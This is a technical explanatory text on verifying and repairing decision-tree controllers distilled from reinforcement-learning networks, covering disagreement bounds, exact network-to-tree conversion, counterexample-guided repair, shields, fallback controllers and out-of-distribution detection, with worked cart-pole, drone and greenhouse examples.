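The first of the two bounds, before the sum over steps, can be much tighter. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove a general form of it, in which the difference in average return is at most the range of possible returns multiplied by the probability that two policies disagree at least once in a run. The number of steps doesn't appear in this bound. Setting the reward to 1 for a run without failure and 0 otherwise gives the bound on failure probability.

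How much this helps depends on whether disagreements cluster. At a rate of 2.1% per step, a 200-step run contains 4.2 disagreements on average. If they occur independently, 98.6% of runs contain at least one, and the bound is still useless. If they all fall in 5% of the runs, the bound adds five percentage points.

A tester can measure this probability directly by letting the network control the system and computing the tree's action at every step. If 600 runs have no disagreements, the bound adds at most 0.5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. Those runs contain 120,000 decisions, but the decisions within a run don't have to be independent for the test to be valid.

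Either policy can also be in control during the test. Foster and colleagues prove that the probability of at least one disagreement is the same either way, because both policies visit the same states until they first disagree. The test states must come from complete runs, with the starts that the requirement covers. A sample spread evenly over the grid could miss the places where drones spend most of their time. VIPER's training set is also unsuitable because it oversamples critical states by design.

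In the drone study, 68% of the disagreements occurred when a drone had at least three others within radio range. Starting the drones in a cluster would therefore probably increase both the disagreement rate and the risk of collision.

### Why the location of a disagreement matters more than the rate

Both bounds treat every disagreement as if it caused a failure, so they are safe but usually far too pessimistic. Foster and colleagues point to a three-state system in which the loss grows with both the disagreement rate and the number of steps, so no general bound that uses only that rate can do much better.

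A tighter estimate must account for how much each disagreement matters. The exact gap between two policies is the sum of the losses V(s) − Q(s, a) along a run, the same identity that explained the corridor with two prizes. *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards* (2025) calls this identity the performance difference lemma and uses it to analyse a program-writing policy. For safety, the loss is how much the tree's action raises the probability of failure if the network takes over afterwards, so it is negative where the tree's action is safer. If ε is the disagreement rate with the tree in control, and no disagreement changes the probability of failure by more than δ in either direction, the failure probabilities of the tree and the network differ by at most Hεδ.

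Two invented trees show the effect over 200 steps:

| | Disagreement rate | Most that one disagreement changes the failure probability, up or down | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagrees only in open space | 2.1% | 0.1 percentage points | 0.42 percentage points |
| Disagrees only just before collisions | 0.01% | 100 percentage points | 2 percentage points |

The second tree disagrees 210 times less often, but its possible gap is almost five times as large.

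Farooq and Iqbal make a similar argument for their drones. Only 7% of the disagreements occurred within a distance of 2 from another drone, which they think explains why the safety results for tree and network are so close. This is plausible but far from a guarantee. The tree and network disagree on 2.1% of decisions, so over 200 steps, 7% of those disagreements still comes to about 0.29 per drone in each episode. The disagreement rate near other drones also depends on how common such states are. If they make up only 2% of all decisions, the tree disagrees there more than three times as often as it does on average.

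The best evidence that the networks are safe is therefore the simulation, in which about 20 of 10,000 episodes had a collision. That puts the collision rate at 0.2%, give or take 0.09 percentage points, which is well below 1%. This evidence does not depend on the extracted tree.

Two recent papers bound gaps similar to the one between a tree and its network. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that policies with similar distributions over whole runs also have similar returns, and gives another bound that compares the policies only in ways that affect the rewards of interest. *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems* (2026) bounds how much a policy's safety can worsen when it moves from a simplified model to the full system, and recommends setting a stricter limit in the simplified model to allow for that loss. The same precaution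 would work for trees. To keep a network's failure probability below 1%, one could prove that the tree's is below 0.5% and show that the transfer adds at most 0.5 percentage points. Neither paper provides a bound on that increase for a tree and its teacher network.

### Checking the network state by state

For a Markov chain with finitely many states, the tree may be unnecessary. The tool COOL-MC starts from the initial state, queries the policy for an action, adds the possible next states, and repeats this until it finds no new ones. It needs only the policy's actions, so the policy can be a network or a tree. It then passes the finished chain to Storm. *COOL-MC* (2026) applies the tool to networks that plan bridge maintenance, and *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) applies it to networks that choose treatments for sepsis. The sepsis study warns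 that results for its model may not hold in real clinics, and choosing a different policy would not fix this.

Farooq and Iqbal used trees because they consider such tools unable to handle teams whose members decide separately and exchange messages. The method also has to visit every reachable state, which is impossible if positions and speeds can take any value. In that case, a proof for a network has to cover whole regions of states at once. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* reports that this is NP-hard even for a single decision.

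### Turning a network into an identical tree

Another way to remove the gap between tree and network is to build a tree that gives the same output as the network for every input. *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers* (Chang, Dahlin and colleagues, 2023) does this for networks of ReLU neurons, the standard kind, which pass on a positive input unchanged and output zero otherwise. As long as no neuron's input changes sign, the network only computes weighted sums. The tree therefore first tests which neurons have positive inputs, and then which action has the highest score.

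Their smallest example has one hidden neuron, which outputs the input x₁ when it is positive and 0 otherwise. The three actions have scores of 0.001, 0 and the neuron's output, and the highest score is chosen. If x₁ ≤ 0, that is action 1. If x₁ is positive, it is still action 1 up to 0.001 and action 3 above that. The resulting tree has two tests and three leaves and matches the network exactly. The method also uses a linear program to detect and skip branches whose conditions contradict each other.

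Chang and colleagues prove that the tree and the network choose the same action for every input, so a proof about the tree also holds for the network. The equivalence assumes exact arithmetic. On a real computer, rounding could make them choose different actions right at a decision boundary. The network can control the system while the tree is used only for verification.

All their conversions took less than a minute. Verification with the tree was up to 21 times as fast as with the network on the mountain car, and up to twice as fast on the cart-pole. But the horizons were short. When they put all the steps into one formula, they could not verify any cart-pole controller beyond ten steps within 60,000 seconds (almost 17 hours). By following sets of states one step at a time, they reached 25 steps.

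The size of the tree depends heavily on the number of inputs. By the formula in their proof, a cart-pole network with four inputs and eight hidden neurons needs at most 326 leaves, and a second layer of eight neurons raises this limit to about 53,000. With 14 inputs, the number a drone observes, one layer of 64 neurons would put the limit above 47 trillion. The drone networks also take messages as input, which would raise it further, though actual trees can be much smaller than the limit.

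The tree is also hard to read. Each test compares a weighted sum of all the inputs with a threshold, so the leaves are no longer boxes, and a rule might begin "if 0.31 times the position minus 1.2 times the angle plus …". The exact tree is best used alongside the small distilled tree. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that software can quickly test whether two trees are equivalent by going through their leaves. Comparing the exact tree with the distilled one would reveal every region where the distilled tree disagrees with the network. For the five-node cart-pole tree and an exact tree with 326 leaves, the comparison takes at most 978 small linear programs.

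Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, keep the exact tree small by building only the branches that at least one training sample reaches. They extrapolate that converting a network with 10,000 hidden neurons would take 3 to 30 minutes and 31 to 630 gigabytes of memory. The tree matches the network up to rounding on the branches it has, but an unseen state may need a branch that hasn't been built. Monke and colleagues can add such branches later, but a safety proof would need the branches for every state the system might reach.

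## Repairing faulty rules and handling situations outside the data

A counterexample shows where a tree fails, but not which rule caused the failure, since the decisive mistake may have come many steps earlier. It also doesn't show whether the tree is the right thing to change. In toy Pong, adding a test at the top of the tree and lengthening the paddle each fixed the same fault.

### Five responses to a counterexample

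Suppose a simulated run of the five-node cart-pole tree ends with the cart rolling off the right-hand end of the track. Nobody has reported such a run, but no proof rules it out. An engineer could respond in at least five ways:

| Response | On the cart | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a rule by hand | add tests on position and velocity | the change is small and readable | somebody has to know the right action |
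| Retrain on the failing region | start training runs shortly before the cart leaves the track | nobody has to know the right action | rules that worked may change too |
| Change the system | lengthen the track | the tree stays as it is | expensive, and often impossible |
| Restrict where the rules apply | release the cart only from starts that a proof covers | needs no new tree | the other starts need another controller |
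| Add a guard at run time | let another controller take over near the edge | can also stop failures that nobody has found yet | the guard needs its own proof and has to keep running |

The obvious edit to make by hand is to push left near the right-hand edge, but that would enforce requirement B, which may forbid the correct way to start braking.

Allowing only starts that are proven safe can exclude much of the start region. For the mountain-car trees that König and colleagues set out to repair, the verifier could prove on average only 55.7% of the start intervals safe, so an operator who released the car only from those intervals would give up almost half of the region.

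### Finding the decision that came too late

Blocking the last action before a failure often doesn't prevent the failure. For example, a car driving towards a wall at 20 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. If its decision tree starts braking only at 30 metres, the car hits the wall at 10 metres per second. No other action at 30 metres would prevent the crash, so the rule to change is the one that applied at 40 metres or earlier.

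Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, automate the search for that earlier decision. Their controllers are digital circuits, not trees, but they also divide the state space into boxes with one action each. The repair works as follows:

1. Follow the reachable set forward until part of it is about to become unsafe.
2. Try other actions there, and record any that avoid the danger.
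3. If there are none, go back one step and look for two safe actions in a row, then three, and so on.
4. Have a solver choose one action per box so that all the recorded repairs hold together, while staying close to the original policy.
5. Resume the verification at the earliest step that the change affects.

Step 4 can fail when two repairs need different actions in the same box. The method then goes further back in time and looks for a different repair.

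On a cruise-control task, where a car must not hit the one ahead, Kresse and colleagues repaired and verified all five of their controllers, and mean reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861. When they supplied the set of states from which a crash is unavoidable, the repair changed 8.2% of the boxes and took about 2 seconds. Retraining the same kind of controller on its failures until it passed changed 96.9% of the boxes and took 25 seconds.

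In another task, a controller had no failures in 1,000 simulated runs, but the verifier could not prove it safe until the actions in 39 boxes were changed. Some of those changes may have been responses to false alarms, since simulated runs almost never visited several of the regions. Such changes do no harm if the new actions are as good as the old ones, but the return should be compared before and after.

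### Why the checks have to run again

Even a small edit to a rule changes which states the system visits. If a new rule pushes the cart left near the edge, the cart may then cross the middle of the track faster than before, and the unchanged rules have to handle states that no earlier run reached.

Requirements on single decisions need rechecking only for leaves whose box or action changed, but the full check is quick enough to run on every leaf. A step-by-step proof stays valid up to the first step at which the reachable set touches a changed rule, and the steps after that need a new proof. Random tests need new starting states, because replaying the failed run shows only that this one run now succeeds. Any argument that extended a result from the tree to its teacher network has to be redone, since the repaired tree intentionally differs from the teacher.

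### Retraining where the proof failed

*VESPA* joins the verifier from the earlier sections to a training program. On the cart-pole, one round goes like this:

1. Verify the tree until some set of reachable states breaks the limit on angle or position.
2. Take the part of that set that breaks the limit and trace it back ten steps, by inverting the system's equations for each recorded action.
3. Train the tree for 100,000 more steps by reinforcement learning. Half of the episodes, on average, start in the traced-back regions and the rest start as usual, so that the tree doesn't forget the ordinary cases.
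4. Verify the new tree.
5. Accept it if the proof covers at least as many steps as before. Otherwise discard it and train the old tree again with different random numbers.

Starting in the violating set would be useless because the failure has already happened there. König and colleagues tried going back 2, 6, 10 and 14 steps on separate trees before settling on 10. On the mountain car, they go back all 200 steps, because a failure to reach the hilltop shows up only at the end and may result from any earlier decision. Every region gets the same share of episodes regardless of size, so even a region that ordinary training would almost never reach is practiced often.

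To test whether the counterexamples help, they ran the same loop with only ordinary starts, still verifying each candidate and rejecting the worse ones.

| | Before | With counterexamples | Ordinary starts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole: mean number of verified steps | 63.8 | at least 92.7 | at least 85.2 |
| Cart-pole: mean return | 496 | 423 | 477 |
| Mountain car: runs that ended in a full proof | 0 of 60 | 53 of 60 | 46 of 60 |
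| Mountain car: mean return | 84 | 92 | 92 |

On the cart-pole, the counterexamples mainly saved time. The loop reached a mean of 85.1 steps after two rounds with them and after ten rounds without them. The verifier ran out of memory in 40 of the 48 runs with counterexamples and in 26 of the 48 without, so many of the figures are only lower bounds and the final difference is hard to judge. No run produced a proof for all 200 steps.

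The median return after repair was still 492, so the fall in return must have come from a minority of trees that became much worse. König and colleagues suspect the cause is that training episodes stop at step 200, whereas the return is counted over 500 steps. A tree that lets the cart drift slowly off the track by step 400 would not be penalized in training. The acceptance rule does not include the return either, and requiring a minimum return in step 5 would have excluded the worst of these trees.

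The mountain-car result is only weak evidence that counterexamples help. Both versions of the loop succeeded in 42 of the 60 paired runs, only the version with counterexamples succeeded in 11, and only the other version succeeded in 4. If the two versions were equally good and the pairs independent, a split at least this uneven would occur about 12% of the time. Most of the improvement seems to come from repeated retraining and verification, whichever starts are used.

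König and colleagues repaired only trees trained without a teacher, using a method that can gradually adjust thresholds and leaf actions. CART can't do this, so the nearest equivalent for a distilled tree is another round of DAgger that adds the teacher's actions in the traced-back regions. This helps only if the teacher can handle those states.

### Changing leaf values without retraining

Cascioli, Jain and colleagues, in *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning*, repair ensembles of about 20 trees for tasks such as stacking blocks or driving a truck on icy roads. They first use a fuzzer to find runs that end in failure, then look for the *faults* in each run. A fault is a decision that can take the system from a state where some policy guarantees safety to one where no policy does.

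The repair makes the smallest changes to the leaves' action scores, measured by the sum of the absolute changes, that stop the faulty action from winning in any faulty state. Suppose that in one such state, two trees give the faulty action "drive" scores of 0.5 and 0.4, and give "wait" 0.3 and 0.4. The totals are 0.9 and 0.7, so lowering one score for "drive" by slightly more than 0.2 is enough. An optimisation program finds the smallest changes for all known faults at once. If no set of scores can fix them all because the trees don't separate certain states, the method adds a tree that does.

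This guarantees that the action will be different, but not that it will be safe. If the new action is also a fault, a later round has to find and exclude it too.

Some of the results, after repair with verification in the loop:

| Task | Unsafe starts, before and after | Runs that reach the goal, before and after | Full safety proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks, first version | 1.1%, 0% | 92.0%, 77.7% | yes |
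| Stacking blocks, second version | 1.3%, 0% | 91.8%, 37.3% | no |
| Airbus parts, five jigs | 100%, 0% | 69.4%, 100% | yes |
| Truck on a two-way icy road, smaller map | 100%, 0% | 17.2%, 13.8% | yes |
| Following a car | 22.4%, 0% | 77.6%, 100% | no |

A start counts as unsafe if the policy can fail from it. The zeros refer only to the starts that Cascioli and colleagues examined, up to 10,000 per task.

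The first block-stacking policy had one known fault. Fixing it lowered the share of runs that reached the goal by 14 percentage points, because the repaired policy began to cycle through the same states. The repair had changed the scores of leaves that also apply in other states, where the old scores had been right. Cascioli and colleagues also tried a narrower repair, which adds a small tree that penalises the faulty action in only one state. It removed the unsafe starts from this task equally well, and 92.8% of runs reached the goal.

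On most other tasks, the narrow repair did little. In the car-following task, 2,224 such patches left 22.4% of the starts unsafe, the same as before. Changing shared leaves helps when similar states need the same correction and does damage when they don't, and only retesting the whole policy shows which happened. Cascioli and colleagues describe block stacking as the only case where improving safety reduced goal-reaching, but their table shows that goal-reaching also fell for the icy-road policy.

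Adding verification reduced the share of unsafe starts on that road, where the loop with fuzzing alone stopped finding faults while 29.3% of the starts were still unsafe. It made no difference to that share on the remaining tasks.

A single distilled tree has the same problem in a cruder form. Each leaf holds just one action, so changing that action changes the decision everywhere in the leaf's box. To correct only part of the box, an engineer has to separate that part with new tests, up to eight of them when there are four variables.

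### Shields

When no repair is good enough, or faults may remain, a guard can check each action before the system carries it out. A *shield* is a guard that holds a set of allowed actions for every state. Under the definition in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the shield replaces the policy's action with an allowed one only if the policy's action is not in the set.

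Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compute a shield from a model with finitely many states. The risk of taking action a in state s, with h steps to go, is

risk(s, a, h) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · risk(s′, h − 1),

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′, and risk(s′, h − 1) is the lowest failure probability that any policy could still achieve from s′. The shield allows every action whose risk is at most a chosen limit. Sometimes all actions exceed the limit although nothing has failed yet. The shield then allows only the least risky one. Other designs switch to a fixed emergency action such as braking.

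The limit applies to each decision, not to a whole run, and the formula assumes that the system behaves as safely as possible afterwards. Suppose each overtaking manoeuvre carries a 5% risk of a crash and the limit is 7.5%. The shield allows them all, and the chance of at least one crash in ten manoeuvres is 40%. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) proves a guarantee for the whole run, which requires the risks allowed at the individual steps to add up to the run's limit. A limit of 1% over 200 steps allows an average risk of 0.005% per step.

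A shield can also be much harder to read than the tree it guards. Rieder and colleagues' shield for a simulated three-lane motorway is a lookup table with 232,216 entries. An equivalent decision tree has 555 nodes, and a tree with 57 nodes is enough to show the states in which the shield restricts the choice of action.

### Fallback controllers

A guard can use a fallback controller, already proved safe in some region of states, instead of a list of allowed actions. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the switching rule. The guard allows the policy's action if every state it could lead to is in the fallback's safe region, and otherwise uses the fallback's action immediately.

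The guard must switch to the fallback before the system leaves the region. If it switches later, the fallback may be unable to recover the system, as with the car 30 metres from the wall.

The three-node cart-pole tree that Bastani and colleagues proved stable could serve as a fallback for the five-node tree. The proof gives a region E(s) ≤ ρ in which E falls as long as the three-node tree is in control. At each reading, a guard computes where the five-node tree's push would take the cart and the pole. If E would stay at or below ρ until the next reading, the guard allows the push. If not, the guard uses the three-node tree's force instead, and E falls. Either way, the system is still in the region at the next reading, so the same reasoning applies at every reading after that. This works only if the run starts in the region, the motor can push gently, and the model predicts the next state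 accurately enough.

König and colleagues point out that a shield must itself be provably safe and must stay in place for as long as the policy runs. Proving this can be easier than proving the tree safe, though, because the proof doesn't depend on what the tree does, and the cart would stay safe even if the tree had 4,200 faulty leaves.

A shielded policy might not be much use, however. *PA-SaR* (2026) reports tests of a simulated search-and-rescue robot in 250 new scenarios. The shield replaced about 37% of the learned policy's commands, and the robot completed its task in 30% of the scenarios. Adding a fallback meant to finish the task raised completion to 40%, but the backup controller then supplied about 65% of the commands. A conventional planner that computes each move from a model completed the task in 94% of the scenarios, though it needed 274 milliseconds per decision. When a shield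 overrides the learned policy this often, the policy needs repair or replacement. Logging which leaf rule the shield overrode each time would show where to begin.

Guards can also cause chatter. The policy steers towards the edge of the safe region, the fallback steers back, and control keeps switching between the two.

### Noticing an unseen state

All of these guards need a model that covers the situation. A broken sensor or a fire in the greenhouse may be in no model, and the tree's rules, with their open sides, give an action as if nothing were wrong. But the training data can show that the state is unfamiliar, provided somebody keeps them:

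1. For each leaf, store the number of training samples and the lowest and highest value of every variable among them. With VIPER, use the whole pool of recorded states, because the weighted draw leaves some of them out.
2. For a new state, find its leaf and compute how far each variable lies outside the stored range. Divide by the variable's typical spread and take the largest result.
3. Choose a threshold on normal data that played no part in fitting the tree.
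4. Beyond the threshold, or in a leaf with very few samples, hand over to a fallback or a person.

Suppose the samples in the greenhouse tree's "open" leaf run from 26 °C to 31 °C, and the samples in its "shut" leaf run from 12 °C to 22 °C (these figures are invented). Temperature is the only variable, so the distance can stay in degrees. A reading of 70 °C is 39 degrees outside its leaf's range, and a reading of −40 °C is 52 degrees outside.

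Of 10,000 further readings from normal days, 40 lie outside their leaf's range, ten of them by more than 1 °C. A threshold of 1 °C gives a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, or about 53 false alarms a year with a reading every ten minutes (52,560 a year). If a real fault occurs once a year, 53 of 54 alarms are false, and the gardener will probably stop checking them. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns of this effect and that missed alarms let dangerous operation continue, so a detector can't guarantee safety.

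Waiting for three unusual readings in a row would remove many false alarms, but it would also delay the response by 20 minutes, which is acceptable for a broken cable but far too long for a fire. A second, wider threshold solves this by triggering a handover immediately when any reading is more than 10 degrees outside the range. Smaller deviations trigger a handover only if they last for three readings in a row.

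The fallback must not rely on whatever has failed. If the thermometer's cable is broken, a fallback that reads the same thermometer won't help, but one that opens the vents at set times might.

Leaves with few samples cause most of the false alarms. If a leaf holds k independent samples, a new one from the same source is equally likely to take any of k + 1 places in the order from lowest to highest, and two of those places lie outside the old range. The chance of a false alarm for one variable, with no margin, is therefore 2/(k + 1), which is 0.05% for 4,000 samples but 20% for nine. Readings from the same afternoon resemble each other, so real leaves raise more false alarms than the formula predicts, as the 40 in 10,000 above illustrate. Critical states are often rare, so their leaves may raise the most false alarms.

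Range checks also miss unusual combinations of values. If a pole in training sometimes leaned far right and sometimes swung fast to the right, but never did both at once, a state with both still lies inside every range. Measuring the distance to the nearest training sample would detect such a state, but this requires storing the samples.

### What detectors have and haven't caught

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors on a neural network that plays LunarLander. Several reliably detected altered sensor readings and sudden changes of conditions. Delayed readings and changes in how the craft responds to its engines were much harder to detect. Leaf ranges probably share this weakness, because a delayed reading is a normal value that arrives too late. One of the eight detectors, designed for such cases, predicts the next state from the current state and action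 and raises an alarm when the prediction is far off.

A sensor that is stuck at 20 °C also passes any range test. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) computes just two numbers for each variable over a window of recent readings, the mean and the similarity of the latest reading to the earlier ones. The similarity is s · exp(−d/σ²), where d is the sum of the squared differences and s and σ are constants. For a stuck sensor, d is zero, so the similarity equals its maximum, s, which a noisy working sensor hardly ever reaches. On standard test tasks, this detector was about five percentage points more accurate on average than strong competitors and used roughly 600 times less computation.

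*Adversarial Example Detection in Deployed Tree Ensembles* (2022) describes how to compare the combination of leaves that an input reaches in a tree ensemble with the combinations in the training data, since manipulated inputs tend to produce unusual ones. This test cannot be applied directly to a single tree, because each input reaches only one leaf and every leaf had training samples. The nearest equivalent might be to look for unusual sequences of leaves over several steps. None of these studies tests leaf ranges on a distilled control policy, so anyone who uses these ranges has to measure the false alarms and missed faults on their own system.

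### Searching for a small tree directly

If a distilled tree keeps failing after repairs, it may be better to do without the teacher. *In Search of Trees* (Demirović, Schilling and Lukina, 2024) describes a method that searches all trees up to a given size and returns the best one, for example the tree that keeps the pole up longest or reaches the hilltop soonest. The method requires a simulator but not its equations.

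A tree of fixed shape with n tests has Pⁿ · Aⁿ⁺¹ candidates, where P is the number of possible tests to choose from and A is the number of actions. With ten thresholds for each of the cart-pole's four variables, P is 40. With two actions, a tree with three tests has about a million candidates, and one with six tests has about 500 billion.

The program skips most candidate trees without losing the best one. Suppose it has just run a tree that tests whether x is at least 1, and the smallest x that passed the test during the run was 2.3. Raising the threshold to 2 would not have changed any decision, so the run would be identical, and the program goes straight to a threshold of 3. For cart-pole trees of depth two and 100 start states, this cut the number of trees it had to run from 2.2 million to 88,000.

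The guarantee has several conditions:

- The system must be deterministic, with a small number of possible actions.
- The thresholds come from a fixed grid, so a better tree may exist between the grid points.
- The tree must be small. With 20 thresholds per variable, trees of depth three took about five minutes on average for the cart-pole and seven for the mountain car, and the time grows exponentially with the number of tests.
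- The result holds only for the start states in the search.

*SPOT* (2025) instead encodes the tree in the constraints of an optimisation problem. It needs a model with a finite number of states, because the constraints assign each state to a leaf.

The search can also prove that no tree of the given size meets the requirement from the chosen starts. An engineer repairing a three-test tree then knows that meeting the requirement will take more tests, finer thresholds or a different machine. If the search does find a tree that balances the pole from 100 starts, that tree may still fail from others, so it needs the same reachability proof as a distilled one.
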